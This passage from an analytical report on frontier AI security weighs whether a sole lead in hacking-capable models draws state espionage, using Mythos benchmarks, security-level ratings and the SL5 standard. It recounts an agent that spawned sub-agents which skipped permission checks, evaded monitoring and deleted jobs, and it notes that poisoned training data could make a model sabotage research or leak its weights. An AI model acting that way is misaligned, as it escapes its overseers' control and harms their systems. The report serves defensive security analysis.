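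The test left out the hardest part of the job, because AISLE had already found the right piece of code for the models, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. AISLE also did not ask the models to carry out an attack. After a reader objected that a small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one consistently identified the repaired code as safe. A tool with so many false alarms would need a lot of human checking.

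Fort argues that a well-designed system around a modest model can make up for these weaknesses, and AISLE has some results to support this. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic complained that AISLE had given the models code snippets with hints. Fort replied that the critic was confusing a small experiment with AISLE's record of finding new flaws in real software. That record includes six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, though the maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools.

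Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reconciles much of this by separating finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Mythos's lead in finding flaws was much less clear. Glasswing's partners reported many more serious flaws than usual in April and May, but they had also received a lot of money to look for them.

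These figures measure distance from a trend, not from a competitor. Since the two models came out in the same spring, the figures imply that Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5 by roughly four or five months of normal progress. AISI's May results, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also suggest that Mythos was ahead. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and also completed a harder simulation that no other model had finished.

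Anthropic was the only developer with Mythos Preview's level of ability for between a few weeks and about three months, depending on how close a rival has to come. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar one for a small group of companies. GPT-5.5 roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview, and by late June US government concern about GPT-5.6 had led to restrictions. Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as the best model for finding and exploiting flaws on 30 June, so it may have kept a narrower lead for longer.

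Chinese and open-weight developers had further to go. The dates in the table follow from the forecasts.

| Forecast | Made in 2026 | Time until others catch up | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Stamos, on open-weight models | April | about 6 months | October 2026 |
| Anthropic staff, on broad availability | April | 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, on Chinese models | May | 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 |

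Stamos, who works for the security company Corridor, gave his estimate in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The wider range is from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, and Amodei's estimate is from PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic had an interest in making its lead seem large and the problem seem urgent, but Stamos's outside estimate is close to the company's lower figure.

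Other developers caught up sooner in finding software flaws than in exploiting them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* points out that by the summer, a researcher had already used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 to find new flaws. But in the British and American government tests that July, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of software compromise.

Anthropic led OpenAI by only a few months, so it was an especially valuable target mainly for an intelligence service that already had a source inside the company or one of its partners. A state willing to steal OpenAI's model instead could wait longer, because the American companies' lead over China was larger than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

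### Chinese reactions

Chinese commentators mostly took Anthropic's claims seriously, and the coverage translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* shows more grudging respect than disbelief. The technology outlet Founder Park pointed out that trailing companies can't distil a leading model that isn't for sale, and will struggle even to learn how it works. It doubted that Chinese companies would catch up as easily as before if American developers regularly withheld their leading models.

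Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China emphasised cyber defence. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as Western ones, but Glasswing gave Chinese companies no access to the model or the flaws it found. Those companies would have to find and fix the flaws themselves, which would leave them exposed for longer. If Chinese officials share this view, they have a defensive reason to spy on Anthropic, because they would want to know which flaws the Americans had found in Chinese systems.

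By August, senior Chinese officials also feared that the United States could use Mythos as a cyber weapon, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Bloomberg's sources, again anonymous, said the officials resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes, and were preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first.

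In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the concern public. His ministry runs the country's civilian foreign intelligence, so he would probably oversee any major operation against an American developer. In an article for the journal of China's internet regulator, Chen cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not discuss China's own hacking.

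By September, Chen had publicly raised concerns about both Anthropic and OpenAI, which fits the idea that states respond to what models can do rather than to whether one company leads alone. But his article is a poor guide to his ministry's secret priorities, because he also used it to attack American export controls and closed models. A second American example helped that case whether or not his officers cared equally about the two companies.

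### Separating the lead from the publicity

There is good evidence that states cared about Mythos. The US government restricted it, American agencies wanted to use it, and China's top intelligence official named it as a danger. The April incident also revealed weak points among Anthropic's suppliers. But no public source measures an increase in state attempts to break into Anthropic's systems, and nobody has confirmed a theft of the weights. Martin notes that reports of software flaws reached record levels after June without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks, but this covers attacks on all targets, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

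Even if intrusion attempts on Anthropic did rise, its lead might not be the cause. The company had publicly described its model as too dangerous to release, which is a very effective way to attract spies' attention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing". Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck compared the announcement to a hacking contest in which getting unauthorised access would count as a win. That comparison explains the forum group's behaviour better than any theory about the strategic value of weights does.

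A state can't react to a lead it doesn't know about, so publicity is partly how a lead attracts attention. The useful question is whether a developer with the same publicity but equally capable rivals would have drawn as much effort. OpenAI's progress provides a possible test, because it reduced Anthropic's lead without removing Anthropic's fame. The three explanations predict different patterns:

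| What drives state effort | Attempts on Anthropic after OpenAI catches up | Attempts on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Being the only developer with the ability | fall quickly | rise as the effort spreads |
| Reaching a certain level of ability | stay high | rise to a similar level |
| Publicity | fade with the news coverage | change little without similar coverage |

Applying the test would require dated records of intrusion attempts on both companies, sorted by the attackers' skill and funding. Hobbyists chase famous targets, so counting them together with intelligence services would exaggerate the effect of publicity. The records would also need a correction for how well each company detects intruders.

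The weeks before the announcement would be especially useful to study, because publicity could not explain a rise in careful intrusion attempts on Anthropic during that time. Anthropic's employees had the model from 24 February, and the company warned US officials about it at least a month before 10 April. An intelligence service with sources in either group could have known about the lead before the public did.

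Other explanations would remain. Anthropic is the most openly hostile to China of the large American developers, and some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI", so its politics may attract attention regardless of its models' capabilities. Withholding a model could also draw more intrusion than being ahead does, as the secret Chinese programme to rebuild ASML's machines suggests. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would be less useful for testing this second explanation, because OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber models.

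Anthropic, OpenAI and American intelligence agencies probably have some of these records, but none has published them in a form that would allow the comparison. The episode therefore makes claim (a) more plausible without confirming it. It lends less support to claim (b), that effort outgrows security, because the one confirmed failure took hardly any effort.

### The case against concentrating control

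Some observers worried more about the response to Mythos than about the model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases give a few companies and government agencies control of AI without fixing the weaknesses that make cyberattacks possible. The think tank expects an open model with similar abilities within a year, so restrictions can only delay wider access. It wants governments to use the delay to fix software faster and make systems more resilient. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less scrupulous companies will follow the precedent.

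The argument is about power and resilience, but it also bears on espionage. If a policy left the best models with one or two approved developers, foreign intelligence services would have fewer targets and more reason to attack each one. Wider release would give them less reason to attack, though largely because hostile states could use the models without breaking in.

Fixing security flaws faster avoids this trade-off. Attackers have less reason to steal a hacking model if the flaws it could find are already fixed, and the repairs give nothing away. The benefit would be smaller for a model that a state wanted for AI research or military planning. Progress on repairs is also uncertain, since the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps American organisations defend their networks.

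## Assessments of how well the leading developers are defended

Claim (b), that the intrusion effort against a sole leader grows faster than its security can, depends on how far the leading developers are from being able to stop a top-priority operation and how quickly their security is improving.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, a level that should stop criminal gangs but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence service. According to Faisal, the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them.

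Two former officials supported the warning on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on security, and thought they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

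Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The ratings could therefore be too high or too low, because outsiders can't see a company's undisclosed defences or its internal mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also notes that the ratings apply to companies rather than particular models. A company might guard its newest model better than its overall rating suggests.

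Still, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, also put frontier companies at roughly SL3. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Their team of three was much smaller than the team of ten experienced professionals that SL3 should withstand. But breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give access to its model weights, which may have had better protection.

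### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's own account agrees with the ratings on the most important point. In an appendix on the security of model weights, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (software flaws that the people who could fix them don't yet know about), as "out of scope" for the company's current protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, lists the attackers within scope as cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop the excluded attackers, and that it was investing heavily in stopping them.

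According to the commentary, Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more sophisticated. And as Anthropic makes its models harder to copy through distillation or to misuse through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

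Anthropic's reasons support the idea that attackers are gaining on defenders, but the first two apply to every large developer. The third applies most to a developer that sells something nobody else does, because a copier it blocks can't switch to another supplier.

By August, Anthropic had an unreleased model that it intended only for its own use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes this "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. This makes Model 2 the kind of model a state would most want for AI research, but its protections don't cover the states most able to steal it.

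In one of two relevant incidents in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company noticed only because one of them deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. A spy would have taken more care. Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all use of such clusters.

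The second incident seems to be the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key, which worked for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a state with the key would have had those two weeks to use the model.

### Attackers left out of the standard

Anthropic's exclusion of some state attackers predates the August report. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it thinks more capable models need. In 2025 the policy required an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for models above certain thresholds, and Anthropic assessed compliance by whether a model was highly protected against non-state attackers. The standard covered state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques but excluded those that specifically targeted Anthropic.

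In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard further. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's online version history (Anthropic, 2026), while the new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore no longer covered an employee bribed or blackmailed by a foreign service, even one without any special skill. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

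Anthropic left states out of the standard because keeping the weights from them seemed less urgent. It introduced the standard mainly because its models might help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons, and a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from that help. This reasoning doesn't work for a model that is unusually good at hacking or AI research, because capable states want those abilities.

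The exclusion matters most for a sole leader. A company with several equals may mostly face campaigns that try the same techniques on hundreds of organisations, which the standard covers. If claim (a) is right, intelligence services assign people specifically to a company that pulls ahead, so it then faces the attackers its standard excludes, even though its defences have not weakened.

The policy has changed a good deal since then. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as the current version and the fifth since February. But thezvi notes that in August the company was still taking only ASL-3 precautions. Version 3.4 also recommends that, across the industry, theft of model weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic's own protections do not cover such insiders.

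### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some leading developers have made some of their commitments depend on what others do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended its measures to the industry and warned that the company's own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

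In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* began separating what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, partly because a single company might be unable to meet the higher security requirements without government help. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the same distinction to risk. It assesses how much danger Anthropic's models add to the danger from other developers' systems, and separately how much danger there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

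An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning behind these conditions. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 36 percent. If the first developer makes its weights impossible to steal, the chance falls only to 20 percent, and it falls less if attackers move their effort to the second developer. A sole leader that made the same investment would reduce the risk from 20 percent to zero.

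Security is partly a collective problem for developers with similar capabilities. Each can point out that its own spending achieves little while the others remain exposed, and if all of them hold back for that reason, none improves. Conditional commitments could in principle solve this, if each company agreed to adopt stronger measures once the others did. But a clause that only lets a company relax its measures when a rival's are weaker can't raise anyone's standard.

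This is a serious weakness in claim (c), that near-peers are safer. Near-peers may each receive less attention from foreign states, but they also have less reason to defend themselves. A sole leader can't excuse weak security by pointing to careless rivals, because those rivals have no equal model to steal. However, a company that pulls ahead after years of relying on that excuse will have a lot of security to build just when it may be attracting more attention from foreign states.

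### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has produced the most detailed plan for stopping a top-priority operation. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The acknowledged contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind.

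The design has two zones. The outer zone is a network with no internet connection, where a developer would train models, run them internally and do research. It could link several sites through encrypted lines. Inside it are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which contain the machines that work directly with the weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves, and researchers can't write and try out code there interactively. They can still experiment in the outer zone, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

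A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave protects the weights even if every other measure fails. If the outgoing connection carried at most 100,000 bits per second (an invented figure), one terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years to get out, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Larger legitimate transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices under guard. The limit could rule out training one model across several distant sites, and Thiergart and colleagues list that as an open question.

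The ten controls that Anthropic described in August show how much a leading developer still has to do to defend itself. The table compares some of these controls with the draft.

| Area | Anthropic, August 2026 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the system | bandwidth limits | physical bandwidth limits around each enclave |
| Networks | separate segments | no external connections at all |
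| Software | approved programs only | approved, tested and signed code only, with no interactive coding near the weights |
| Access to weights | approval by two people | approval by two people, at least one with the highest internal clearance |
| Staff and devices | hardware keys, approved devices and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | five levels of vetting and monitoring, and two cleared people present in secure areas |
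| Buildings | not among the ten controls | windowless where possible, shielded against eavesdropping, entered through interlocking doors |

Several of Anthropic's measures, such as limiting outgoing data and requiring two people to approve access, are early versions of what SL5 needs. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies those six. The biggest differences from SL5 are in networks, buildings and vetting, which are hard to change quickly.

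Some of the protections SL5 requires don't exist yet. For example, AI chips would need to protect model weights even from an attacker who controlled the surrounding computer or physically held the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some protections, and that commercial security designs don't consider physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues propose research on hardware that would protect weights directly, and call stopping top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

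Training data is another unsolved problem, because an attacker could hide harmful content in it to make a model sabotage research or leak its own weights. The draft requires developers to isolate outside data until they have screened it, but says that the best available screening can't stop sophisticated attackers. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's powers.

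Even a perfect enclave would protect secrets less well than weights. At 100,000 bits per second, a 100-kilobyte description of a training method could leave in eight seconds, and a researcher could also remember the method. The draft includes measures to protect secrets, such as soundproofed rooms, but these can't stop a cleared employee from talking outside.

Recent discoveries have made defending the leading developers more urgent. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Mehta adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. An intelligence service might value such a finding as much as a model, and the finding could be far smaller than one. Both companies therefore have something worth stealing, so a developer could be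 a target without being the sole leader.

### Time, money and slower research

Estimates of how long it would take to reach SL5 differ mainly in what they assume has already happened. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, earlier estimated about five years. Counting from 2024, that matches the Task Force's target.

| Estimate | Time to SL5 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sella Nevo | about five years | a start from the industry's position at the time |
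| Thiergart and colleagues | ready by 2028 or 2029, then at most six months to activate | developers begin the slow preparations now |
| Dean, for *AI 2027* | about 12 months from SL3 | a top-priority effort by the US government |

Dean's estimate looks optimistic compared with the draft. Chip makers need years to add security features, and developers have to request them early in a chip's design. A government could speed up construction and vetting, but it couldn't easily add new circuits to chips already installed in a data centre.

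So far, developers and the Task Force have produced more plans than finished SL5 facilities. The Task Force has a draft standard and a technical group of about 100 people. By October 2024, Anthropic had planned many of its current controls, as well as fake model weights to catch intruders and regular sweeps for listening devices like the one staff later found at OpenAI.

The cost is harder to estimate than the time. A developer would have to pay for shielded buildings, two sets of encryption equipment from different suppliers, guards, vetting and spare staff, since some work would need two cleared people. These costs could be large for most companies but modest compared with what frontier developers spend on computing power. The delay to research probably matters more than the money. Rosen thinks companies need to isolate their systems, restrict staff access and control their suppliers more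 tightly, and that these steps could slow the development of new models.

If security measures slowed a developer by 10 percent, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an example, it would lose a little over a month of progress each year. A company level with its rivals would fall behind, but a sole leader with a 12-month lead would still be almost 11 months ahead after a year. Although the leader might fear that the security would give its rivals time to catch up, theft could eliminate its whole lead at once.

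Isolation would also suit some leaders better than others. The draft's main example is a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling it. It could keep that model on a network without outside connections. Near-peers that compete for customers can't do that with the models they sell, because millions of people need access to those models. Anthropic could therefore isolate Model 2 more easily than Fable 5.

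### The gap and its direction

OpenAI and Anthropic are at about security level 3 (SL3), two levels below what a top-priority target would need. SL3 is not enough to defend against a standard state operation, and the top cyber nations can run many of those each year.

That weakens the link between a lead and the risk of theft. If a standard operation can probably defeat a developer's defences, making the developer a top priority may make theft faster or quieter, but can't make it much more likely. Near-peers at SL3 therefore have little protection against standard operations, even if no state singles them out. Extra attention would matter more to a company at SL4, which could probably resist a standard operation but not a top-priority one.

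Security has probably improved since 2024. That June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI had found "pitiful" defences against espionage at some top laboratories. Dean's forecast put the leading companies at SL2 until 2026. If both his estimate and the December ratings are right, they have risen by about one level. At the same pace, they would reach SL5 around 2030, but the last two levels are much harder to reach than the first three.

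Attackers have improved too. SL3 is defined by what attackers with certain resources can do, and the rapid progress that AISI has measured in AI hacking lets a small team do more. A defence that met SL3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet it. Developers can use the same AI models to repair their systems, but Anthropic expects attackers to gain.

The gap between the leading developers' security and a top-priority attacker's abilities is therefore probably not closing, and it may be growing. This supports the part of claim (b) about inadequate security, but not the idea that a lead causes the inadequacy. OpenAI and Anthropic received about the same rating even though Anthropic had a clear lead in cyber ability in the spring, and both would be too weak to stop a determined state whichever of them was ahead.

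Mythos Preview had no equal for between a few weeks and about three months, while the Task Force hopes that a fully prepared developer could activate SL5 within six months. If the next lead is equally short, a sole leader will lose it before its strongest defences are ready. Every company with a realistic chance of leading would therefore have to put those defences in place before anyone knew which company would need them.
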